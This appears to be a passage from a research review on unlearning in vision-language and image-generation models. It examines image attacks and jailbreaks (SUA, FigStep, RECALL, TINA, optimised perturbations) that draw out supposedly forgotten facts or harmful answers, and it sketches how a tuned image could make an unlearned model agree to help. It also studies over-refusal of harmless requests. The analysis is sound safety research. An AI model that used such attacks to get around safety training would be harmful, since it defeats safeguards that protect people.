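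Individual answers could provide better evidence. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the unlearned model said that a man had attended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but with the perturbation it correctly named the University of Edinburgh. The model was already answering fluently, so restored fluency can't explain the change. The correct answer might still have been a lucky guess, but many such corrections would be hard to explain without surviving knowledge. The researchers don't report how many of the 124 correct answers replaced fluent mistakes rather than nonsense.

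The comparisons with simpler attacks don't settle whether SUA recovers forgotten facts or mainly helps the model answer in the right form. Sampling six answers and keeping the best gained only three correct answers, so the forgotten facts weren't easy to recover by resampling. The random noise was weaker than the perturbation, with a standard deviation of 4/255 against a limit of 12/255, but it probably wouldn't have done much at full strength either. A more useful control would be a perturbation tuned on the same photographs with the answers shuffled between people. This would push the model to answer in the right form without favoring the correct facts. If it worked nearly as well as SUA, most of SUA's gain would have come from the form of the answers.

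### Limits of the test

*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, reports that soft prompts are too powerful to test unlearning reliably, because an attacker can use them to make a model produce facts it has never seen. This objection applies less to SUA, because its perturbation must keep pixel changes within a small limit and work on questions outside the tuning set.

All the people in the tests are invented, and the models learned about them through extra training shortly before unlearning. Models usually learn facts about real people from many documents during their original training. Deeb and Roger's results on text suggest that unlearning may remove such facts less thoroughly, which would make them easier to recover.

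The unlearning method may also have helped the attack succeed. Zhang and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a model's existing weights and trains small matrices added to them. This limited change might be more likely to suppress facts than to remove them. The researchers didn't test unlearning that updated all the weights, and they tested only two unlearning algorithms, gradient difference and NPO, on models with at most 8 billion parameters.

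Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no black-box result either, and they didn't test whether a perturbation made on one unlearned model works on another.

Their study also did not test a retain-only model, which never learned the facts. If the perturbation raised that model's score by almost as much, the gain would not be evidence of hidden knowledge. Chen and colleagues made that comparison in 2026.

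## The same perturbation tested on a model that never learned the facts (2026)

Chen and colleagues tested SUA, the image attack that Zhang and colleagues designed, on a retain-only model, which had never learned the facts. The attack succeeded on about 56% of the test questions, compared with about 71% on a model trained on the facts. A model can't recover facts it never learned, so most of the attack's success must come from something else.

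### Ten unlearning methods and a control

Chen and colleagues used MLLMU-Bench and chose 10% of its invented people as the ones to be forgotten. They trained one model on everyone and a retain-only model on everyone except those people, then applied ten unlearning methods to the first. They chose the settings for each method before running the attacks, so they didn't tune any method to resist the attacks.

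Six of the methods are gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, RMU, MMUnlearner and MANU. The other four are:

- **KL:** gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions about retained people.
- **UNDIAL:** trains the model on its own earlier predictions, after lowering the scores of the correct words.
- **MIP-Editor:** finds the chains of neurons that carry a fact and edits only those.
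- **SMFA:** trains a small add-on to refuse, then deletes the parts of it that conflict with retained knowledge.

SUA uses the gradients of the model under attack, so each model gets its own perturbation.

The table gives their resistance scores (1 minus the attack's success rate), the SUA success rate, and the average probability each model assigned to the correct answers before any attack.

| Model | FigStep | Typed jailbreak | Rephrased image | SUA | SUA success (%) | Answer probability |
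|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone | 0.860 | 0.740 | 0.688 | 0.292 | 71 | 0.499 |
| Retain-only | 0.930 | 0.797 | 0.667 | 0.438 | 56 | 0.254 |
| RMU | 0.890 | 0.767 | 0.777 | 0.292 | 71 | 0.493 |
| MANU | 0.850 | 0.783 | 0.777 | 0.292 | 71 | 0.469 |
| KL | 0.880 | 0.763 | 0.780 | 0.333 | 67 | 0.489 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.890 | 0.787 | 0.810 | 0.333 | 67 | 0.489 |
| SMFA | 0.850 | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.333 | 67 | 0.488 |
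| NPO | 0.790 | 0.807 | 0.747 | 0.458 | 54 | 0.345 |
| UNDIAL | 0.920 | 0.853 | 0.830 | 0.479 | 52 | 0.355 |
| MMUnlearner | 0.830 | 0.847 | 0.863 | 0.583 | 42 | 0.190 |
| Gradient difference | 0.900 | 0.860 | 0.833 | 0.646 | 35 | 0.168 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.000 |

### Only the excess over the control counts

Without the retain-only row, the RMU result would look like a disaster for unlearning, because the attack drew correct answers to 71% of the questions about forgotten people. But it did so for 56% when there was nothing to recover. The relevant figure is the difference between the two success rates $s$:

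$$\text{excess} = s_{\text{unlearned}} - s_{\text{retain-only}} .$$

For RMU this is about 15 percentage points, the same as for the model that had unlearned nothing. For NPO it is −2 points, so the attack gives no evidence that any of the knowledge remains after unlearning. For gradient difference it is −21 points.

A negative excess is usually a sign that the unlearned model is damaged, as with the scores of zero on CLEAR. The subtraction is then unreliable, because it assumes that the unlearned model can guess as well as the control. A damaged model could score below 56% even if it still contained some of the facts.

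The other attacks give even less evidence of recovered knowledge. Rephrased images drew the correct answer from the trained model 31% of the time and from the control 33% of the time, which supports the earlier suspicion that such pictures can give the answer away. These two models' scores are consistent with a 48-question test, but several of the other models' scores aren't, so the unlearned models may have been tested on different questions. FigStep succeeded 14% of the time on the trained model and 7% on the control. It reached 21% on the NPO model, more than before unlearning, which gives some idea of how noisy these figures are.

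### Can a perturbation contain the answers?

An image has plenty of room for answers. Under Zhang and colleagues' limit of 12/255, each pixel value can move by up to 12 steps in either direction or stay where it is, which gives 25 possibilities. A perturbation for LLaVA-1.5 can therefore carry at most

$$336 \times 336 \times 3 \times \log_2 25 \approx 1.57 \text{ million bits}.$$

Choosing one of MLLMU-Bench's 145 jobs takes about 7.2 bits, so the answers to 600 such questions would fit into about 4,300 bits. The perturbation can hold at most 1.57 million bits, and a model could probably read very little of that. Still, lack of space doesn't rule out an attack that hides the answers in the perturbation.

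What does rule it out, in a properly designed test, is that the attacker doesn't have them. Let $D$ be the tuning examples, $\theta_r$ the weights of the retain-only model, and $Y$ the answer to a test question about someone who appears in neither. The attacker computes the perturbation $\delta$ from $D$ and $\theta_r$ alone. In the notation that Deeb and Roger used to define removal, if $Y$ is independent of both, then

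$$I(\delta, \theta_r;\, Y) = 0 .$$

The attacked control can then do no better than a good guesser who has studied the tuning examples.

A perturbation can score well by making common answers more likely, even if it contains no facts about the people in the test set. Suppose a third of the people in a benchmark enjoy hiking. A perturbation tuned on a few dozen of them could make "hiking" a likely answer to every question about hobbies, and it would be right a third of the time on any model. Holding out the test questions prevents the attacker from putting their specific answers into the perturbation, but it doesn't prevent this kind of guessing, so the experiment also needs a retain-only model.

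In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) raised a similar objection to text attacks. They considered the 100-token prefix that Łucki and colleagues had used to restore answers about hazardous biology. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a prefix can encode about 1,500 bits. Storing the correct answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the prefix has just enough capacity to store them.

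This calculation proves less than it seems to, because the attackers tuned the prefix on only six questions. By the same count, an image perturbation has about a thousand times the prefix's capacity, so counting bits would be a reason to doubt every image attack, even a carefully designed one.

Feng and colleagues' experiments are more useful. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the biology questions until it overfitted, tuned a prefix on this copy with seven of the questions, and then gave the prefix to the original model. The original's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix might have carried a few answers over from the copy, which had seen them in training. It might also have made the original better at multiple-choice tests, or brought out things the original already knew, since that model had not undergone unlearning.

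In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, which was released before the TOFU benchmark existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. This significantly raised its accuracy on other TOFU questions. They attribute the increase to patterns in the benchmark that help with unseen questions. However, they wrote ten questions per author, so some test questions may have been about authors in the training data. Deeb and Roger's control for invented birth years showed a much smaller effect, so the size of the effect depends on how predictable the answers are.

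Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers limit and disclose how much information an attack could inject. That would help, but for images a matched control is more informative because it measures what the attack actually injects.

### Forty-eight questions and a weakly trained model

Chen and colleagues don't report how many questions they used for SUA, but all twelve scores are consistent with a total of 48. If that total is right, the attack succeeded on 34 questions with the trained model and 27 with the control. If the two sets of results were independent, a gap of at least seven questions would arise by chance about 14 to 20% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 points higher for the control to 34 points higher for the trained model.

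The models presumably answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might be more precise. If the trained model correctly answered every question the control did, plus seven more, the gap would be hard to attribute to chance. Chen and colleagues report only totals. They also don't report results from repeated runs, so it is unknown how much the result would change with a newly tuned perturbation.

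The answer probabilities suggest that the gap isn't just noise, because models that gave the correct answers a higher probability generally had higher SUA success rates. The six models with probabilities of 0.47 to 0.50 had success rates of 67 to 71%. The three with probabilities of 0.25 to 0.36, including the control, had rates of 52 to 56%, and the two at 0.17 and 0.19 had rates of 35 and 42%. It's unclear what the attack adds as a test, since measuring the answer probability gives nearly the same ranking without any optimisation.

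A bigger problem is that there was little to unlearn. On questions about the people to be forgotten, the trained model had filled in only one more blank out of 96 than the control. In the benchmark's separate test set of new poses and reworded questions, the control did better, scoring 13.54% against 11.46% on fill-in questions and 40.41% against 27.35% on multiple choice. The trained model had learned something, because it gave the correct answers about twice the probability that the control did, but it had learned much less than Zhang and colleagues' original model, which filled in 56% of the blanks.

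The experiment therefore can't show how much Zhang and colleagues recovered. A model that has learned the facts firmly may retain more of them after unlearning, and its excess over a control could be much larger. The two studies also may not have measured the same thing. If Chen and colleagues' 48 questions were half of their 96 fill-in questions, the perturbation would have raised the control from roughly 12% to 56%, far more than the 17-point gain Zhang and colleagues achieved on a model that had once known the facts. It seems more likely that Chen and colleagues used a different question type or a looser scoring rule. They don't specify the question type, scoring rule or pixel limit for this test.

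What the control does establish is that an attack of this kind can produce a high success rate with no forgotten knowledge behind it.

### A broken model resists every attack

Gradient ascent got a perfect score against FigStep, the typed jailbreaks, rephrased images and SUA. It also scored zero on six of seven tests of general ability, and in the published examples it often produced repetitive text. Chen and colleagues note that it may have resisted the attacks partly because it was broadly unable to answer. Their combined robustness score still ranks it first, because the formula gives higher scores for lower attack success rates, down to zero. A fairer formula would give higher scores for results closer to the retain-only model's, the standard they recommend for membership inference.

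Unlearning with gradient difference caused less obvious damage, apparently leaving the model unable to handle multiple-choice questions. It answered only 0.85% of those about retained people correctly, though guessing would score about 25%. It still filled in 15.63% of the blanks about the same people correctly. SUA's low success rate on this model could have a similar cause.

Such damage can also make relearning look like recovery. Chen and colleagues retrained each model on the same forget-set material and scored how thoroughly it still seemed to have forgotten, with higher scores meaning fewer correct answers. The score for gradient difference fell from about 0.90 to 0.77, while the score for the control, which had never learned the facts, barely moved, from about 0.77 to 0.76. (The starting scores come from applying the paper's formula to its other results.) The unlearned model ended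 up at about the same level as the control, so its larger drop does not show that relearning uncovered hidden knowledge. Comparisons with a control therefore need to include the final scores as well as the changes.

### Which measures detect knowledge

All these comparisons depend on a score that shows whether a fact is stored in a model. To find out which scores do this, Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on six datasets, using five learning rates for each. Three datasets contained the target facts, one in the original wording, one in paraphrase and one with longer answers. The other three left the facts out. Of these, one added wrong answers about the same people as decoys, and another added biographies of other people as decoys.

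The separation scores given earlier for some measures come from these models. Chen and colleagues also tested whether each measure's result held after two changes to the unlearned models. One was quantisation, which stores each weight in 4 bits and can bring back suppressed answers. The other was relearning alongside a retain-only model. The table gives selected results, and a score of 1 is perfect.

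| Measure | Separates models with and without the facts | Stable under quantisation | Stable under relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in accuracy | 0.626 | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.766 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.964 | 0.921 |
| BLEU | 0.910 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.950 |
| Answer probability | 0.924 | 0.928 | 0.789 | 0.887 |
| Comparison with a retain-only model (KS test) | 0.991 | 0.900 | 0.727 | 0.888 |

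BLEU, which counts short runs of words that an answer shares with the correct one, scores best overall. The stability columns need some caution, because a measure that can't detect knowledge won't change when knowledge returns, and so it looks stable. Fill-in accuracy is the obvious example. Answer probability scores lower because it changed more for unlearned models than for the control during relearning, but a sensitive measure should do that if some of the facts had survived.

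The first column matters most for deciding whether a model ever learned something, and probabilities do better there than answers. Most published results on image attacks count answers, so they rely on the weaker measure. Five membership-inference scores, which also use the model's probabilities or gradients, did worse than answer probability, at 0.586 to 0.826.

Even the better measures can mislead outside the conditions of this test, which used ordinarily trained models that had not been attacked or unlearned. After MANU removed neurons, ROUGE-L on questions about forgotten people rose from 0.242 to 0.402. Removing neurons can't have taught the model new facts, and the score for retained people rose by a similar amount, so the change was probably in the style of the answers.

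On the KS test in the main comparison, the retain-only model was further from the retain-only reference (0.150) than the trained model was (0.140), and further than nine of the ten unlearned models. A model should be at zero distance from itself, so the reference must have come from a different model or a different set of answers.

Chen and colleagues also tried a linear probe, a simple classifier used to detect the facts in the model's internal vectors. It detected almost nothing in either reference model, even the one trained on the facts, so its failure on unlearned models is very weak evidence that they lost the facts.

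### The same doubt about image generators

Researchers who study image generators have run into the same difficulty. Unlearning in these models aims to stop them from producing certain content, such as images in a painter's style, and an attack succeeds if the forbidden content appears in the output. *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) describes RECALL, an image attack on versions of Stable Diffusion that had undergone ten kinds of unlearning.

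RECALL starts from a reference picture of the forgotten content. It blends one part of that picture with three parts random noise and then adjusts the blend until the unlearned model treats it like the reference. Stable Diffusion draws by predicting the noise in a picture and removing it, so the attack minimises the difference between two predictions:

$$\min_{z}\; \big\| \epsilon_\theta(z_t, h) - \epsilon_\theta(z^{\text{ref}}_t, h) \big\|^2 .$$

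$z$ and $z^{\text{ref}}$ are compressed versions of the attack picture and the reference, $t$ marks the amount of added noise, $h$ is the text prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise the unlearned model predicts. During the search, RECALL also mixes small amounts of the reference back in. It then gives the model the finished picture with the original prompt.

The table shows average success rates in percent across the ten unlearning methods.

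| Input | Parachute | Church | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 19.0 | 26.4 | 59.6 |
| Reference picture alone | 83.2 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Prompt and reference picture | 69.2 | 34.6 | 37.2 |
| RECALL | 97.0 | 73.4 | 97.4 |

The parachute result is weak evidence about whether the model still remembered parachutes. When given an unoptimised picture of a parachute, the model produced a parachute 83.2% of the time, presumably because it only had to redraw the picture. The other two results are better evidence, since the reference picture alone rarely or never worked. But RECALL steers its picture towards the reference throughout, so some of the content could still come from the reference.

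Liu and colleagues answer this doubt by measuring how much RECALL's outputs vary. The outputs differed from one another about as much as outputs from text prompts did, and much more than those made from the reference picture alone. This makes simple copying unlikely, but they didn't test what a model that had never seen a church would draw from the same input.

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) had already tried something close to that control. It used textual inversion, which searches for a new word vector that makes the model draw a given subject. The method worked much worse for subjects that were poorly represented in the training data, including in a test with two small models trained from scratch. Finding a word vector that works is therefore reasonable evidence that the model had learned the subject.

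Attacks that can adjust more numbers don't pass this test so easily. *TINA* (2026) describes a search for starting noise that makes an unlearned generator reproduce a chosen picture with an empty prompt. The paper called success "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge had survived. A few months later, *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the same work, reported that an unconstrained search could make even a randomly initialised model reproduce the target. That model had learned nothing, so the picture must have come from the optimised noise.

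Xiang and colleagues responded by penalising noise patterns that differ too much from those in ordinary image generation. In their control experiments, the penalty suppressed the false reconstructions from untrained models. The constrained attack still recovered forgotten content across twelve unlearning methods, which is much better evidence that these generators still contained it.

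## Unlearning as a defence against image jailbreaks (2024 to 2026)

Developers could defend against image jailbreaks by making a model unlearn harmful answers, so that nothing harmful remains for an image to elicit. In experiments on small open VLMs, this sharply reduced the success of existing image jailbreaks. But it mostly trained the models to stop answering harmful requests, and none of the experiments shows that it removed the underlying knowledge.

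### Unlearning with text alone

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested whether a developer can protect a VLM against harmful pictures by unlearning with text alone. Visual tokens and words enter the language model in one sequence, so a language model that no longer writes harmful answers might resist both. They left the vision encoder and projector unchanged and trained the language model to minimise

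$$L = -0.5\,L_{\text{harm}} + L_{\text{refuse}} + L_{\text{keep}} .$$

$L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful answers. Training increases this loss, as in gradient ascent. $L_{\text{refuse}}$ is the loss on a fixed refusal to the same requests, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ penalises changes to the model's predictions on ordinary questions.

The table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's answers that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged harmful. The Jailbreak in Pieces images are those that Shayegani and colleagues tuned to imitate forbidden pictures, and JailBreakV is a varied collection of jailbreaks that combine pictures and text.

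| Training | Typed requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 | none |
| Unlearning on text | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Unlearning on FigStep | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 | 14.7 |
| Refusal training on FigStep | 15.1 | 61.1 | 38.2 | 13.7 |
| Refusal training on JailBreakV | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 14.3 |

Text unlearning worked about as well on LLaVA-1.6, where harmful answers fell from 54.9% to 2.1% on Jailbreak in Pieces and from 40.7% to 1.6% on JailBreakV. Three volunteers, who didn't know which model had written which answer, saw similar drops on LLaVA-1.5. They judged 92% of the original model's answers to Jailbreak in Pieces harmful, compared with 8% after text unlearning. The sample was small, with 252 answers across all the models and tests.

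The side effects looked mild. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about ordinary pictures stayed at about 68%, but a model trained to predict human preferences scored its answers to typed questions at 0.31, down from 0.49.

Chakraborty and colleagues found that unlearning with pictures takes about six times as much computation as unlearning with text, and they conclude that it has no added benefit. Their comparison doesn't establish that conclusion, because the picture version used only FigStep, which has a single visual style, while the text version used a much broader set of harmful requests. Refusal training on the more varied JailBreakV pictures did almost as well as text unlearning against the Jailbreak in Pieces attack. The researchers themselves say that covering many kinds of harm matters more than including pictures.

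Balaji and colleagues later tried unlearning on JailBreakV, which the earlier study had not done. It reduced LLaVA's harmful answers on held-out JailBreakV examples from 51.1% to 2.4%, so unlearning with images can work well when the images are varied. Text unlearning still looks like the better starting point, because it needs fewer resources and its effect carried over to image inputs more reliably than the effect of image unlearning carried over to text.

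### SafeEraser and over-forgetting

A model can score well on these tests by refusing too much. Chakraborty and colleagues checked ordinary questions, but not harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. *SafeEraser* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that includes such questions.

SafeEraser has 3,000 images and 28,800 question-answer pairs. The harmful material covers illegal activity, weapons, violence, hate speech, sexual content and privacy, with ten keywords per category and 40 images per keyword. Many of the questions leave the harmful subject to the picture, for example by asking how to carry out the activity it shows. The retain set has harmless questions about the same images and keywords.

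The researchers applied four unlearning methods to LLaVA-1.5: gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL, and preference optimisation, which trains the model to decline. All four nearly eliminated harmful answers, even to questions the model hadn't seen in training. But when they paired the forget-set questions with harmless pictures, the models rejected every question. The researchers call this over-forgetting and attribute it to the models having learned to react to the wording of the questions rather than the harmful content.

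Their remedy, prompt decoupling, adds these harmless pairs to the training, with the original model's answers as the targets. For gradient difference, the full loss is

$$L = -\alpha L_f + \beta L_r + \gamma L_d ,$$

where $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the losses on the forget and retain sets, $L_d$ is the loss on the harmless pairs, and the other symbols are weights. The table gives results in percent for the 7-billion-parameter model, first without the remedy and then with it. General ability is an average over eight standard tests.

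| Method | Harmful answers to unseen questions | Harmless pairs rejected | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.5 | 0 | 64.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 / 1.5 | 100 / 28.5 | 15.3 / 28.2 |
| Gradient difference | 1.6 / 0.5 | 100 / 28.0 | 26.1 / 50.7 |
| KL | 1.2 / 2.8 | 100 / 28.9 | 37.7 / 58.3 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.1 / 0.2 | 100 / 30.3 | 63.7 / 64.4 |

In the detailed results for the two model sizes, the remedy cut rejections of harmless pairs by 66 to 73 percentage points, a clear improvement but smaller than the abstract's figure of 79.5% suggests. The results also depended on the balance of the weights. Gradient difference worked well with $\alpha = 0.5$ and the other two weights at 0.75, but with $\alpha = 1.5$ and the others at 0.25, the model again rejected every harmless pair and scored zero on a test of science questions.

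"Rejected" seems to include nonsensical answers. The first three methods almost never produced an actual refusal to a harmful question, and the researchers describe their outputs as meaningless, so the same models probably did not actually refuse every harmless pair.

Some rejections may also be correct, since a request for hurtful remarks about the people in a picture is harmful whoever they are, and so is a question about filming someone secretly. This could be one reason the remedy worked unevenly. The 7-billion-parameter model still rejected about 60% of the harmless pairs in the privacy category, but under 10% of those about sexual content.

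Chen, Deng and colleagues then tried four jailbreaks on the models unlearned with gradient difference and KL. Three changed only the text, using role play, a poem or ten worked examples, and the fourth printed the harmful keyword beside the picture. Success rates were 3.3% to 4.9% without the remedy and 0% to 2.9% with it. These rates are hard to interpret because the researchers don't report how well the same jailbreaks worked on the original model, and because a model that answers harmful questions with nonsense will also resist most attacks. They report no jailbreak results for preference optimisation, which had looked best in the main comparison.

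### Irrelevant answers in place of refusals

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for unlearning over refusal training. It found that VLGuard, a popular safety training dataset, links certain opening words to refusals and others to normal answers, and that VLMs trained on it learned this shortcut. Refusal training cut LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful answers from 64.3% to 0.2%, but the rate rose to 55.0% when the researchers reworded each request to begin with a word typical of harmless questions and allowed three attempts. A similar change to harmless requests raised the refusal rate from 4.5% to 91.8%.

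Unlearning was much less sensitive to these changes. With RMU, the same rewording raised harmful answers from 1.3% to 10.2% and refusals of harmless requests from 1.3% to 7.6%. NPO did nearly as well.

However, the RMU model refused only 4.8% of the original harmful requests and gave irrelevant answers to 94.0%. This is roughly what RMU's design would produce, since it replaces the model's internal vectors for such requests with noise. Counting refusals is therefore a poor way to detect over-forgetting in this model, because it would miss irrelevant answers to harmless requests. Accuracy on ordinary picture questions fell by only 1.5 percentage points, so any over-forgetting was probably not widespread.

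An irrelevant answer is no better evidence of forgetting than a refusal. The text model that Łucki and colleagues attacked also produced gibberish on hazardous topics after RMU, but fine-tuning it on ten unrelated examples brought back most of its score.

### Removing a behaviour and removing knowledge

Suppose a model explains how to pick the lock in a photograph. A developer could train it to stop, and it would then get a perfect score on a test that uses photographs of locks. But the model might still contain knowledge of how the pins in a lock work, and use it to answer an exam question or write a repair manual. To test for that knowledge, the developer would have to ask factual questions with known answers and compare the scores with those of a model that was never trained on the subject.

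Neither Chakraborty and colleagues nor Chen, Deng and colleagues ran such a test. Both measured whether an answer was harmful, and an answer can be harmful without being correct. SafeEraser's forget set consists of answers that LLaVA-1.5 wrote itself. The researchers checked that these were harmful, relevant, complete and fluent, but not that they were accurate. For hate speech, it isn't clear what knowledge there would be to remove.

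Text unlearning also explicitly trains the model to refuse, so it can succeed without making the model forget anything. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' examples, the unlearned model correctly identified drug equipment in a picture, said what it was for, and then declined to help.

Balaji and colleagues compared the internal vectors of models before and after text unlearning with the same three-part loss, using a similarity score on which 1 means no change. FigStep's success rate against LLaVA fell from 86% to 1%, but the similarity score for LLaVA's vectors on harmful pictures was still 0.95. Across the three VLMs they tested, most of the change was in the last layers. This is consistent with a model that processes the harmful request much as before and then responds differently. It isn't proof, because the overall similarity score might stay high even if unlearning had deleted a few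 specific facts.

The more varied pictures of written requests reportedly brought back 58% to 69% of harmful behaviour, but that figure counts every reply without a standard refusal phrase, including nonsense. Llama Guard classified only 16% to 39% of the replies as harmful. That range may be too low, since human judges found that the classifier missed 74% of harmful replies from unlearned models. The true rate probably lies between the two ranges.

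Balaji and colleagues report that limiting the unlearning to the most influential parts of the network cut the classifier's figure to zero. But with the settings from their other experiments, 62.5% of LLaVA's replies and 63.5% of InstructBLIP's still contained no refusal phrase. Given how much the classifier misses, the true figure is probably above zero.

### Attacks tuned on the unlearned model

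All of these attacks existed before the unlearned model did, or at least made no use of its gradients. Let $L(\theta, \delta)$ be an attacker's loss when a model with weights $\theta$ receives an image with perturbation $\delta$, where a lower loss means a more successful attack. If $\delta_0$ is a ready-made perturbation and $\theta_u$ the weights after unlearning, then

$$\min_{\delta} L(\theta_u, \delta) \;\le\; L(\theta_u, \delta_0) .$$

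The best perturbation for the unlearned model is at least as effective as the ready-made one, and may be far more effective. A ready-made attack can therefore show that a defence fails, but if the attack doesn't work, that is little evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who has the weights and tunes a new image.

Neither Chakraborty and colleagues nor Chen, Deng and colleagues report an attack tuned on the unlearned model. The Jailbreak in Pieces images are a partial exception, because that attack tunes them on the vision encoder alone, which text unlearning leaves unchanged. Remaking them for the unlearned model should give much the same images, so the low success rate is good evidence that unlearning defends against this particular attack. But the attack only uses the image to give the model a harmful subject, and does not search for an image that would undo the language model's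 unlearning.

Chen, Yao and colleagues tested RMU with an optimised text attack, and only 2.3% of harmful requests succeeded. This was a weak test because they tuned the text on the original LLaVA, using a single harmful request. Even on that model, the attack raised the success rate only from 64.3% for plain requests to 72.9%.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on invented people, a perturbation tuned on the unlearned model elicited far more correct answers than FigStep did. Safety unlearning might resist such attacks better, but nobody can tell from the published tests.

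A proper test would tune an image to make the unlearned model begin its response by agreeing to help, with no harmful content in the target text, and then test the image on new requests. If the model gave harmful answers, the defence would have failed, regardless of earlier test results. If the attack failed, the researchers would need to show that the same procedure works on the original model. A successful attack would show that the harmful behaviour had survived unlearning, but not that the answers were correct.

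### Hazardous technical knowledge

Nobody appears to have published an image attack on a VLM made to unlearn hazardous technical knowledge, such as the biology in the WMDP benchmark. Balaji and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no multimodal equivalent of WMDP existed. Other tests of recovery in VLMs use different material, such as the names of celebrities in Lin and colleagues' work.

SafeEraser's weapons category comes closest in subject. All four unlearning methods cut LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful answers in that category from 77.6% to zero. But nobody has checked how much real technical knowledge the original answers contained. A 7-billion-parameter model can easily write confident instructions that wouldn't work, and training it to stop wouldn't remove a dangerous capability.

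Most of the tools for a better experiment already exist. Open-MMUnlearning, the test framework from Chen and colleagues, supports both the SafeEraser data and Zhang and colleagues' image attack, although its own comparison of methods used only data about invented people. Researchers could also make a VLM unlearn a subject covered by WMDP, pair WMDP's text questions with a picture, tune a perturbation of the picture on a few of the questions and test it on the rest. Łucki and colleagues' text prefix is a close precedent.

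The control, a VLM that never learned the hazardous material, is harder to obtain. Researchers could start with O'Brien and colleagues' text models, which were trained on data with most of that material filtered out. They could add the same vision encoder to a filtered model and an unfiltered one, then unlearn the subject in the unfiltered model. By comparing the two, they could measure how much knowledge an image recovers beyond better guessing.
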